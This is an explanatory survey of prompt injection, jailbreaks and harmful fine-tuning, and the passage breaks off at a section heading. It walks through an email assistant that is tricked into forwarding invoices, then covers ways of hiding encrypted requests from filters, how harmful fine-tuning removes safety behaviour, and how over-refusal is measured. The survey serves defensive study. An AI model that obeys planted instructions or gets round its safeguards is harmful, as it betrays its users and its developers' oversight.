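# Prompt injection and misbehaviour caused by fine-tuning on user data: protections inside the model

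## The two dangers and the protections a model itself can carry

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of text fragments, called tokens, and predicts what comes next. Its output depends on its input text and on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Outsiders can influence both. In a prompt injection, text in the input makes the model follow whoever wrote that text instead of the instructions it should obey. Fine-tuning, the further training of a model on a smaller dataset, changes the weights. If outsiders wrote part of that dataset, the model can learn behaviour that the developer did not want.

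A company might build an email assistant on a language model, connect it to a customer's mailbox and instruct it to summarise messages, draft replies and send mail on request. One morning the user asks for a summary of the night's mail, which includes a stranger's message containing an instruction for the assistant to forward last month's invoices to an outside address. If the assistant forwards them, that is a prompt injection. Nobody broke into a server, and the user typed nothing unusual. The attack doesn't change the model's weights, so deleting the message removes the threat.

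Some months later the company retrains the model on logs of past sessions, hoping for replies that sound more like its customers, or a business customer uploads its own mail archive and orders a customised version. The records may include sessions in which the assistant obeyed a stranger's message, or a few dozen planted examples. Training makes the model more likely to produce whatever the records contain. Deleting the stranger's message no longer helps, because the fault is now in the weights, where it can affect every mailbox the model serves.

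### One row of tokens

A model receives a conversation as a single sequence, even though a chat window shows separate messages. OpenAI (2025) documents the format used by gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download and train further). Every message has one of five roles. System messages hold settings such as the date. Developer messages hold the application builder's instructions and the list of tools. User messages contain what the person types, assistant messages contain the model's output, and tool messages contain tool results, such as a web page or the contents of an inbox. Software writes each message as a special token, a short header that includes the role, another special token, the content, and a closing token. It then joins the messages and adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there.

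For the email assistant, the row contains, in order, the settings, the company's instructions, the user's request, the assistant's call to the mailbox tool, the night's messages under a tool header, and an open assistant turn. The stranger's paragraph is in the same row as the company's instructions, closer to the end.

OpenAI also ranks the roles for cases of conflict, with system at the top, followed by developer, user, assistant and tool. Such a ranking is called an instruction hierarchy, and model developers train models to respect it. In a standard language model, only this training enforces the ranking. On an ordinary computer, the processor stops programs from writing into the operating system's memory. A language model has no equivalent barrier, because every token passes through the same weights and any earlier token can affect the next one.

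The markers get their meaning from training too. *Chat templates*, a guide from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, explains that a chat "is still just a sequence of tokens." It compares two chat models derived from the same base model, Mistral-7B. They mark the user's turn differently, and each would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. If the software leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

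Markers still offer some protection. Each has its own token number, so an application can make sure that nothing in an email turns into a genuine marker. But it cannot control the sender's wording. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models identify the source of a passage largely by its style, and that when style and marker conflict, they tend to follow the style. If a paragraph in an email sounds like a user's request, the model can therefore give it some of a user's authority, despite the tool header above it.

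### Injections and jailbreaks

In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that OpenAI's GPT-3 would abandon a translation task if the text to be translated contained an instruction to write something else, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain tricks. A day later, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection", after SQL injection. That attack works when a program builds a database command by pasting a visitor's entry into a string, so that any command syntax in the entry becomes part of the command. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the data separately. Willison wanted the same for language models, but added in April 2023 that it looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the architectures of the time. One OpenAI model already accepted the instruction and the input as separate parameters, but text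 in the input could still override the instruction.

These first cases are direct injections, meaning that the attacker typed the overriding text. The harm falls mostly on whoever runs the application. Willison describes a recruitment startup that launched a Twitter bot on 15 September 2022 to answer posts about remote work. Strangers soon got it to reveal its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president.

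*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described indirect injection a few months later. It pointed out that everyone had so far assumed the user and the attacker to be the same person. When an application fetches web pages, files or mail, a third party can leave instructions in them. The paper demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser and responded to instructions on it that the user could not see. The victim is then the user, who may lose data or get a doctored summary. An assistant that both reads and sends email could also pass the injection on to the user's contacts, like a computer worm. The paper also lists a case in which a user copies text from an attacker's website and pastes it into the chat without noticing the instructions inside. This case is borderline because the text arrives through the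 user's own channel, even though a third party wrote it and the user is the one harmed.

A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. Greshake and colleagues describe early versions, which set up a fictional scenario without restrictions or pretended to switch on a "developer mode". If the owner of the mailbox talks the email assistant into writing a convincing phishing letter, the letter harms the people who receive it and perhaps the developer's reputation. Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap. Early authors often called jailbreaks prompt injections, while Ye and colleagues treat jailbreaking as the broader term and count a jailbreak as an injection only if it imitates a higher-ranking source, as when a user message poses as a system message.

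*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a wider survey, adds "supply-chain injection", in which the attacker's text sits in a retrieval database or in the training data. Injection through training data is also a fine-tuning problem, and is more commonly called data poisoning. The attacker plants examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants, often only when a particular trigger appears.

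### What fine-tuning does to the weights

Supervised fine-tuning, the plainest kind, starts from a set of example inputs, each with the answer the model should give. For an input *x* and a desired answer made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the training software computes a loss:

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here θ stands for the weights and p_θ for the probability the model gives to the next desired token. A token that the model already expects with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one it expects with probability 0.1 adds about 2.3. The software then works out in which direction each weight would have to move to lower the loss, and moves all of them a little way:

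θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The step size η is small, and the software repeats the step over batches of examples, often hundreds or thousands of times. Many services leave the original weights frozen and train a low-rank adapter instead. For a weight matrix W, they learn two thin matrices, B and A, and the model computes with W + BA. At rank 4, the adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 33,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. Training the adapter takes fewer resources, but its effect on behaviour can still be large.

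The fine-tuning loss covers only the examples in the dataset. It has no term for refusing to help a thief or for ignoring instructions in a stranger's email unless someone adds one. The model keeps these behaviours to the extent that the updates happen not to change them.

Other kinds of fine-tuning use a different training signal in place of desired answers. In preference tuning, as Google Cloud describes it for its Gemini models, the data are pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several candidate responses and a reward function scores each between −1 and 1. Both methods also change the model's weights, making it more likely to produce whatever kinds of response people chose or the reward function scored highly.

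Three terms describe what can go wrong: data poisoning, harmful fine-tuning and emergent misalignment. Harmful fine-tuning removes a model's safety behaviour through data chosen for that purpose or mixed into ordinary data. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example starts to behave badly in general. For example, an email assistant trained on replies that hide product defects might begin to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects.

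### How other people's data get there

A fine-tuning service lets customers upload data, and the provider trains and hosts the customised model. Google's tutorial *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* shows how little work this takes. The customer uploads up to 1,000 examples of article summaries, starts a job on Gemini 3.5 Flash with a rank-4 adapter, and receives the address of a new model after around 45 minutes. The customer never sees the weights, as Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) notes, but can still change how the model behaves.

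In *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) distinguish customers who upload harmful data on purpose from those who collected it unknowingly and could not filter it out. They consider the unintended case more common. Providers do not usually repeat their safety training after a customer fine-tunes a model. According to Huang and colleagues, repeating it for every request costs too much and may harm the performance the customer paid for.

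OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to start since 7 May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to create new jobs after 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Google's fine-tuning service remains open.

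Ordinary users can also affect the weights when a provider trains on their chats and ratings. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined the May 2025 privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and the training data could include uploaded files. Opting out, where a company allows it, has exceptions. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a user who has opted out and then clicks thumbs up or thumbs down submits the entire conversation along with the rating.

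Whether a stranger's email can enter the email assistant's training data depends largely on the provider's terms. Anthropic's *Is my data used for training* excludes raw content fetched by a connector, such as a file from Google Drive, from rated conversations, but text that someone copies into the chat may be included. Under similar terms, a stranger's email would stay out of the training data if the assistant only fetched it through a connector, but could get in if the user pasted it into the chat. Business customers generally have more protection. OpenAI does not train on their inputs and outputs by default, though an organisation can choose to share them, including its fine-tuning data.

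With open-weight models, there is no provider between the user and the model. Anyone with suitable hardware can train a downloaded copy on any data, and those without the hardware can rent it. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers models such as Meta's Llama 3.1. The model's developer doesn't see the data or the result, and cannot recall the copies.

### Inside the model and around it

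A model-level guardrail is a protection in the model's weights, input format or internal activity. Examples include training the email assistant to treat mail as information and never as orders, and a detector that monitors the network's internal activity while it processes the stranger's message. System-level protections are outside the model. They include a separate filter on incoming mail, a permission limit that lets the assistant send only to known contacts, and ordinary code that asks the user before anything leaves the mailbox. These protections can work even when the model follows an attacker's instructions. However, they aren't part of the weights, so someone who downloads the model is sure to get only the protections in the weights, and can alter those with further training.

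Researchers differ on where to draw the line between model-level and system-level protections, especially for separate classifier models. A classifier that reads each email and blocks suspicious ones is itself a neural network, and may come from the same developer as the assistant, but by the definitions above it is a system-level protection. Wang and colleagues sort defences into text, model and execution levels. They put separate classifiers at the text level because these work on input and output text, and reserve the model level for changed weights and detectors that read the model's internal activity. Of the 41 defence papers in their survey, 18 fall under text, 16 under execution and only 7 under model.

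### Measuring an attack

The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is either the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal or the share of test cases in which the attacker achieves it within a set number of attempts. The two versions can differ greatly. If an injection works once in a hundred tries, the rate per attempt is 1%, but an attacker who sends a hundred emails, each with an independent 1% chance, succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are seldom independent, since a model that resists one message will often resist near copies of it, but repeated attempts still raise the attacker's chance of success.

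Researchers also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (Sandoval, Fenchenko and Chen, 2025), which reports work from 2022, scored outputs by textual similarity and counted an attack as successful above a certain threshold. A different threshold could have given different success rates. With the one used, attempts to replace the model's task succeeded 24% of the time against the largest GPT-3 model and 8% against the older, smaller GPT-2.

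Ye and colleagues used a stricter criterion in their tests of agents, which are models that act through tools. An attack counted only if the agent uploaded a file of secrets to an outside server. A standard injection hidden in a web page succeeded 0 to 2% of the time against every model but one, where it succeeded 26% of the time. When the hidden text also imitated the model's own reasoning, the rate rose to 56–70%, although the models and the task were the same. A low success rate for one attack is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist a different one.

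The difference between static and adaptive attacks matters when testing a defence. A static test runs a fixed list of attacks, whereas an adaptive attacker revises the attack to beat the particular defence. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of 37 attack papers already used automated search to improve the attacking text, while research on defences and benchmarks still relied mainly on hand-written templates.

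An assistant can also reach an attack success rate of zero by ignoring every request in every email, but it would then fail when its user says "do what Anna asks in her last message". Refusing or ignoring harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones is called over-refusal, and an attack success rate means little unless over-refusal is measured too. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark of tasks in which the agent has to act on what it finds, and reported that many defences had looked good on earlier benchmarks because they suppressed outside content altogether. Work on harmful fine-tuning also needs two measures, and Huang and colleagues use a harmfulness score after training and accuracy on the customer's own task.

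Different kinds of evidence about these dangers and protections answer different questions. A proof can settle whether a guarantee is possible, but only for systems that meet its assumptions. Controlled experiments, in which researchers change one thing and hold the rest fixed, are the best way to find out whether a training method or dataset caused a change, though they usually use static attacks and often small models. Adaptive attacks are a harder test. If they succeed, the weakness is certain, but if they fail, the attackers may have lacked time, money or a good idea. Studies of a model's internal activity can suggest why a protection works and whether it depends on something shallow, such as the style of known attacks, but a signal that accompanies a behaviour need not cause it. Deployed systems show what real attackers and users do, but their records are incomplete. If the email assistant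 forwards the invoices and nobody notices, nobody files an incident report, and outsiders rarely learn how many attempts failed.

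## What theory says can and cannot be guaranteed

A proof about prompt injection needs an exact statement of what a model should do with a stranger's text. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, supplied one. They treat a model as a function g with two inputs, an instruction and some data. They then take a task s, a piece of data d and a probe x, which is a short extra request, and compare the model's outputs with the probe on either side:

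sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

D measures how far apart the two output distributions are, and E averages over many combinations of task, data and probe. A model that just joins its two inputs scores zero, while one that carries out the probe only when it appears in the instructions scores high.

Nobody can compute this directly, because a model has too many possible outputs. Zverev and colleagues instead use probes with a one-word answer, called the witness. In one example, the task is to judge the sentiment of a paragraph about a failed product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has almost certainly answered the probe. Suppose a model gives the witness in 80 of 100 cases when the probe is in the instructions, and in 60 of those 80 cases it also gives the witness when the probe is in the data. The other 20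 cases give it a separation score of 20/80, or 25%. Its utility score, which measures how often it answers probes placed in the instructions, is 80%.

On 9,160 test cases, nine models scored between 13% and 73% for separation. Fine-tuning raised the average separation of the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but their average utility fell from 67.8% to 50%. The models are now old, so the definition of separation is more useful today than these scores. Its weakness for security is that the score is an average over harmless probes, whereas an attacker looks for the worst case. A model could score 99% and still obey an injected instruction every time it is phrased in one particular way.

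### The missing boundary

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C. It argued that the comparison with SQL injection, which gave prompt injection its name, is dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix exists. Sending data separately from the query prevents SQL injection because the database engine enforces the division. Training a language model to prefer some sources, or marking which part of its input is data, is an attempt to impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that does not have one.

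David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them, as when the email assistant forwards invoices for a stranger. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but for language models he recommends reducing the likelihood and damage of injection, and not using a model at all where the remaining risk is intolerable. His argument is based on how models work and is not a proof, and he says only that injection "may never be totally mitigated".

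Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) tried to turn the same idea into a theorem in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. A model represents each token as a vector of numbers called an embedding, and the word "send" gets the same embedding in the company's instructions as in the stranger's email. If a vector is equally likely to come from a trusted or an untrusted passage, an ideal observer guessing which from the vector alone has an error rate of ½(1 − TV). TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of vectors, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. At a TV of 0.98, even the ideal observer is wrong 1% of the time. Untrusted tokens also feed into the computation that decides on refusals and tool calls, and no finite amount of training can certify the model's behaviour on infinitely many ways of encoding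 the same content. Pant and colleagues conclude that nothing inside such a model can guarantee perfect control.

The theorem is weaker than it sounds. The overlap is obvious for single tokens, but a model can also use the position, the markers and the surrounding text. Pant and colleagues assume, rather than derive, the overlap for the deeper vectors that combine all of these. Their result also does not quantify how often failures occur, so a model that errs once in a billion emails would satisfy it as well as one that errs every day. It does not cover designs that enforce a separation, such as separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, hard limits on what untrusted tokens can influence, or an outside program that authorises tool calls. *ASIDE* (2025) partly separates the two by rotating the embeddings of data tokens, so that "send" has one vector as an instruction and another as data,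 but later layers still process both kinds of token together.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, object to treating prompt injection as a problem of separating instructions from data. An email may ask for a travel refund and add that the head of department has approved it. The claim of approval is not an instruction, so a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would still have to decide whether to believe it. Their theorem compares two situations that look identical to the agent, one in which the approval is real and one in which an attacker made it up. If the agent pays with probability p, it pays the attacker with probability p and refuses the honest request with probability 1 − p. The two error probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is ½ or more.

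The proof takes three lines and is hard to fault, but it applies only where such a pair of situations exists. The agent can resolve the ambiguity if it can check a signature or ask the head of department. How often real agents face claims they can't verify is an empirical question. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect this to become more common as agents work with less supervision. They found that two versions of Meta's injection detector, given only the email, identified false claims of authority about as well as guessing would.

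### Limits on trained behaviour

Developers might hope to train a bad behaviour down to such a low probability that it no longer matters. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain assumptions this fails against someone who controls the prompt. They describe the model's distribution over text as a mixture of an ill-behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved one P₊:

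P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Training makes α, the weight on the ill-behaved component P₋, small. The attacker then writes a prompt from sentences that P₋ is much more likely to produce than P₊. By Bayes' rule, each sentence multiplies the odds of P₋ by roughly e^β, where β measures how distinguishable the two components are. After n sentences the odds are about αe^(βn), so P₋ dominates once n exceeds (1/β) log(1/α). The exact bound adds small terms that depend on how closely the attacker wants the model to match P₋.

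Making the bad component rarer gives the defender little protection, because the length of the attack needed grows only logarithmically. With an α of one in a hundred million and a β of 5, both within the range that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's Llama models, four sentences are enough to make the model misbehave. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds fewer than two sentences. A fixed protective prompt helps more, since the attack has to grow in proportion to the prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's own refusals also make the attack harder. To test the theory, Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 to be disagreeable, sampled sentences from it and fed them to the original chat model, which became disagreeable after about three sentences, close to the prediction.

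The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The ill-behaved component must behave badly after every possible prompt and remain distinguishable from the other component however long the text gets. Nobody can extract such a component from a real model to inspect it, so the experiment used a retrained copy instead. The theorem would not apply if training removed a behaviour completely, but it is hard to see how a developer would confirm that α was exactly zero. The theorem also measures an attack by the number of sentences it needs, not by the effort of finding them. An attacker without a badly behaved copy to sample from has to find them another way, perhaps through thousands of attempts that the provider can notice.

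### Limits on filters

Filtering prompts before they reach the model does not always avoid this problem. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for some models no efficient filter works. Their construction uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a known, long time and that extra processors cannot speed up. One such puzzle is to square a number t times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two large primes. Whoever chose the primes can use them to compute the answer faster.

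The attacker encrypts a harmful request so that decrypting it requires solving a puzzle. The encrypted bits look random, so the attacker can use them in place of the random numbers a text generator normally uses to choose between plausible next words. The resulting prompt looks innocent. The target model recovers the bits from the choice of words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and follows it. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot solve the puzzle in time, and without the solution it cannot distinguish this prompt from a harmless one. A related theorem covers filters on the model's output, even those with more computing power than the model.

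The proof needs time-lock puzzles to exist, which cryptographers generally believe, and a filter much weaker than the model. More importantly, it needs a model that searches its prompts for hidden puzzles. Ball and colleagues built that model for the proof and concede that its behaviour may be contrived, but they answer that cryptographic weaknesses have often looked contrived until someone exploited them, as in a 2016 attack on Ethereum contracts that took over $60 million. Their argument is a fair reason not to promise that a filter catches everything, but it doesn't estimate how much effort it takes to get past a particular filter in front of a particular commercial model.

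*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) uses geometry to reach a similar conclusion about defences that rewrite prompts. In a simplified version, all prompts lie on a line from harmless to harmful, with a threshold in the middle, and the rewriter leaves every prompt below the threshold unchanged. If it also treats similar prompts similarly, it must leave the prompt exactly at the threshold unchanged too. Where harmfulness rises steeply enough beyond that point, some clearly unsafe prompts also get through. The proof is sound, but it doesn't apply to filters that block messages, because they can treat nearly identical prompts differently. It also doesn't cover training or changes of architecture.

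Ball and colleagues conclude that safety cannot come from filters outside the model, while David C tells developers to rely on safeguards outside it. These positions are compatible because the proof concerns filters that must classify a text as harmful or harmless. Removing the email assistant's send function requires no such classification.

### Keeping the stranger's text away from decisions

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), takes this approach. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026), CaMeL divides the work between two models, as Willison had proposed. A privileged model plans the work and issues the tool calls but never reads untrusted data directly. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data and can only return values. The system also labels data by origin and blocks it from sensitive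 destinations where the labels forbid it.

Suppose the user asks the email assistant to summarise the night's mail and send the summary to Anna. The privileged model writes the plan from that request alone: fetch the mail, have the quarantined model summarise it, and send the result to Anna. Even if the stranger's message completely fools the quarantined model, it cannot add a step that forwards invoices, because the quarantined model cannot call tools. This is a much stronger guarantee than training can offer, since it does not depend on how the model responds to the attack. However, it covers only the assistant's actions, so the stranger can still put a false statement into Anna's summary.

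*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) works out what can be proved about agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted. It compares each agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and restrictions but a model that never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if an injection can make it reveal only what the reference agent would also reveal. For example, if an assistant sends its user's free times to anyone who asks for a meeting, it still counts as secure when an injection extracts those times, but not when an injection extracts a password reset code.

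His main theorem concerns a "fence", a rule that withdraws tools. Every plan is secure in this sense if the fence removes every tool that an injection could call, does so no later than the first untrusted read, and never gives them back. If an agent reads the email first and locks its send function afterwards, the injected call can go out in between. The proof checker Isabelle/HOL verified the theorem. It assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call, that secrets don't affect when the model follows an injection, and that the attacker sees the agent's messages but not their timing. The theorem covers data leaks but not other harms, such as an injection that makes the agent delete files.

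These restrictions make an assistant less useful. A fenced assistant can't answer an email after reading it, and Dongol notes that an agent forbidden to do anything would pass his test. Asking the user for approval restores some of the lost functions, provided the user approves the exact message. If the approval covers any use of the send function, an injected call can use it before the intended one. CaMeL's separation also limits the assistant, because a plan written in advance cannot include whatever Anna asks for in her last message. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that an agent cut off from outside content will ignore the department head's approval even when it is genuine. According to Garby, the two-model split is a rigid design choice, and systems that track information flow often loosen their guarantees to stay usable. A buyer would have to examine those exceptions as closely as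 the proof.

### What protected weights would have to do

None of these designs helps once an attacker can train the model. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) sets out four conditions for a model that withstands harmful fine-tuning.

The central condition is resistance. Under strong resistance, the model's measured harmfulness never exceeds the highest level the defender accepts, however many steps of harmful training it undergoes. Under weak resistance, it stays within that level long enough to exhaust the attacker's budget. Stability requires the protected model to do about as well on harmless tasks as the unprotected one. Generalization requires the protection to hold against harmful examples the defender never had, either of the same kind or, more ambitiously, of a different kind. Trainability requires the model to learn harmless new tasks in about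 as many steps as it would without the protection. Rosati and colleagues treat trainability as optional, but warn that without it ordinary users would have a reason to remove the protection.

The conditions tend to conflict because gradient descent works the same way on every dataset. Weights that barely respond to training would resist an attacker, but they would also be useless to a paying customer who wants to fine-tune the model. A defender who blocks only the updates produced by known harmful examples keeps the model trainable, but an attacker can use different examples. Deleting the underlying ability would leave less to restore, but it would also reduce stability, because writing a phishing email takes the same skill as writing a sales letter. This is a reason to expect trade-offs, not a proof that the four conditions can't all hold together. Early results are consistent with such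 trade-offs. The method in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) slowed harmful training without preventing it and reduced general performance somewhat. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that protection often failed when the attacker changed the data or the training method.

Strong resistance has a further limit for open-weight models, because an attacker with enough computing power can discard the weights and train a new model from scratch. Rosati and colleagues exclude this case and leave it to controls on computing power. The realistic goal for open-weight models is therefore to make harmful training take more resources, and any claim of protection needs to specify the attacker resources it covers.

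Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a reason why safety training might be so easy to undo. They treat a model as a program that compresses its training data and has limited room to store the patterns. Pretraining, the first stage of training, uses much more text than safety training. If it uses k times as much, their theorem implies that training on a small amount of new data worsens the model's fit to the safety data roughly k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. They call the resulting tendency to return to pretraining behaviour elasticity.

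The theorem does not establish that a fine-tuned model must revert to its pretraining behaviour. It describes a model trained on all the data together, whereas real fine-tuning comes last and starts from weights that safety training has already shaped. It also assumes that each dataset follows a Pareto distribution. But Ji and colleagues report experiments in which models lost their safety training quickly and then changed more slowly as they neared their pretraining behaviour. These results make elasticity a plausible hypothesis about why a small dataset can do so much damage.

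## Experiments in training models to rank their sources of instruction

Researchers train a model to put its user's instructions above those in a stranger's email by planting instructions in text that the model should treat as information, deciding what the right response would be, and adjusting the weights until the model gives it. The methods differ mainly in where the right response comes from and how precisely the training signal identifies the mistake.

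### The first training sets

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) set out the first version of OpenAI's ranking, with system messages above user messages and user messages above tool results. The paper divided lower-ranking instructions into aligned and misaligned ones. The model should follow aligned instructions, which fit the higher-ranking ones, as when a customer asks a car-sales bot to speak Spanish. Misaligned instructions oppose the higher-ranking ones or are unrelated to them, and the model should ignore them, or refuse if it cannot otherwise continue.

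For aligned instructions, a language model wrote compound requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split them into parts. The researchers spread the parts over messages of different rank and trained the model to respond as if the whole request had come in the highest-ranking message. For misaligned instructions, they trained it to respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranking message. To collect such responses for tasks like translation, they told a model to treat any instructions in the text as more text to translate. They discarded the cases where GPT-4 judged that the injection had worked, then trained without that warning. For web browsing, they trained an attacker model to plant instructions in search results and rewarded it for confusing the original model.

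Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a copy trained only on general-capability data. Robustness improved by up to 63%, with a large gain against attempts to extract the system message. It also improved by up to 34% against attacks deliberately left out of the training data, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than the browser. The 34% is better evidence than the 63% that the training generalised, but the attacks were static, and Wallace and colleagues expected powerful adaptive attacks to still succeed.

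The trained model also refused or ignored harmless requests more often on two tests, one with innocent questions about the system message and one with permitted requests worded like jailbreaks. The training data was also designed to treat every instruction in a web page or tool result as misaligned, so it would not train an email assistant to do what Anna asks, even when the assistant's user tells it to.

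StruQ, short for "structured queries", was published by Sizhe Chen and colleagues in the same year. It uses reserved delimiters to separate an instruction field from a data field, and fine-tunes the model to answer the first and ignore any instructions in the second. Wallace and colleagues note that StruQ has two levels and rules out following any instructions in the data field, while their hierarchy lets the model follow lower-ranking instructions that don't conflict with higher-ranking ones.

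### Pairs of right and wrong responses

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning shows the model only what to write. *SecAlign* (2024) also showed it wrong responses to avoid. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) describes that method and corrects a serious fault in it.

In Meta-SecAlign, the application puts the user's request in a user message and all untrusted text in a new type of message called "input". In one training example, the user wants a recipe for a given dish, and the input message contains the word "omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The right response is an omelette recipe, and the wrong one is a history of yoga. Chen and colleagues built 19,157 such examples from a public set of everyday instructions and trained with a loss called direct preference optimisation (DPO):

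L(θ) = −log σ( β [ log( p_θ(y₊|x) / p_ref(y₊|x) ) − log( p_θ(y₋|x) / p_ref(y₋|x) ) ] )

Here x is the input with the planted question, y₊ the right response and y₋ the wrong one. The model being trained gives the whole right response the probability p_θ(y₊|x), and a frozen copy of the original model gives it p_ref(y₊|x). The first logarithm measures how much more likely training has made the right response, and the second does the same for the wrong one. Their difference, multiplied by a constant β, is the margin m. The function σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) converts the margin to a number between 0 and 1, and the loss approaches zero as that number approaches 1.

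At the start, the two models are identical, so the margin m is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the recipe by 5 and lowers that of the yoga history by 25. With β at 0.1, as in these experiments, the margin is 3 and the loss about 0.05. The example's effect on the weights is proportional to σ(−m), which has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.05. This reduction keeps the model near the original and so protects its other abilities.

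SecAlign's training examples always placed the injected instruction at the end of the data. When Chen and colleagues applied the method to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the model learned to ignore whichever instruction came last, which was a simpler rule than the intended one. They discovered this on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in which a model uses tools for jobs such as banking, travel and office work. The last instruction in these tasks is often the user's own request, and the model sometimes returned nothing. It completed 6.2% of the tasks, compared with 59.8% for the original model.

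Meta-SecAlign changes the training examples in two ways. It plants the instruction at the beginning of the data in 45% of examples and at the end in 45%, and the other 10% imitate a finished conversation turn followed by a new request. It also uses the original model to write both responses, the right one from the clean input and the wrong one from the planted instruction alone. The 70B model completed 84.5% of the AgentDojo tasks with the full method. In separate tests by Chen and colleagues, this fell to 15.5% without the varied positions and to 15.5% with responses from an older OpenAI model.

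Training the model on responses from GPT-5, a far stronger model, worked less well than training it on its own responses. With GPT-5's responses, the model completed 57.7% of AgentDojo tasks. On SEP, Zverev and colleagues' set of separation tests, attacks succeeded in 36.2% of cases, compared with 4.0% after training on self-written responses. This is probably because another model's responses differ in style as well as content, so part of the training goes into imitating the style.

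The full method reduced attack success on the 70B model from 99.7% to 4.0% on SEP and from 14.7% to 1.9% on AgentDojo. None of eight measures of usefulness fell by more than 2.7 points. This training included no tool use, so the protection carried over to a new kind of task. The low AgentDojo rate may be partly due to the test set-up, which repeated the user's request after the tool results, itself a simple defence. The completion rate was also higher than the original model's (84.5% against 59.8%), but this gain did not appear in the other models tested, and Chen and colleagues could not fully explain it.

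They also tested whether the model could paraphrase imperative sentences without carrying them out. It succeeded 78.9% of the time, against 19.8% for the original model. A user would want this from an assistant that summarises mail full of requests. However, nearly all the attacks in these tests came from fixed templates. An attack that used the model's own gradients to search for a disruptive suffix still succeeded 47.1% of the time, and later attackers broke both StruQ and Meta-SecAlign.

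### Marking the source on every token

A role marker identifies the source once, at the start of a message, and the network has to carry that information forward to every later token. Some researchers therefore changed the input vectors themselves. Instructional Segment Embedding, which Wu, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, learns one additional vector for each role and adds it to every token in that role:

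h = E[token] + S[role]

The word "send" enters the network as E[send] + S[user] when it appears in the user's request, and as E[send] + S[tool] when it appears in a stranger's email. The application assigns the role, so the email's sender cannot change S[tool] to S[user] by rewording the email.

ASIDE's rotation needs no new vectors. It splits a data token's embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The rotated embedding has the same length as the original and is perpendicular to it. Both designs remove the input overlap that Pant and colleagues' theorem assumes.

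The model still has to learn what the difference means, because adding S[tool] to a token doesn't prevent the network from obeying it. These designs therefore supplement the training methods. The ranking signal can weaken as later layers mix information from many tokens, so Kariyappa and Suh (2025) also added it to the network's intermediate layers.

### Tasks that a script can grade

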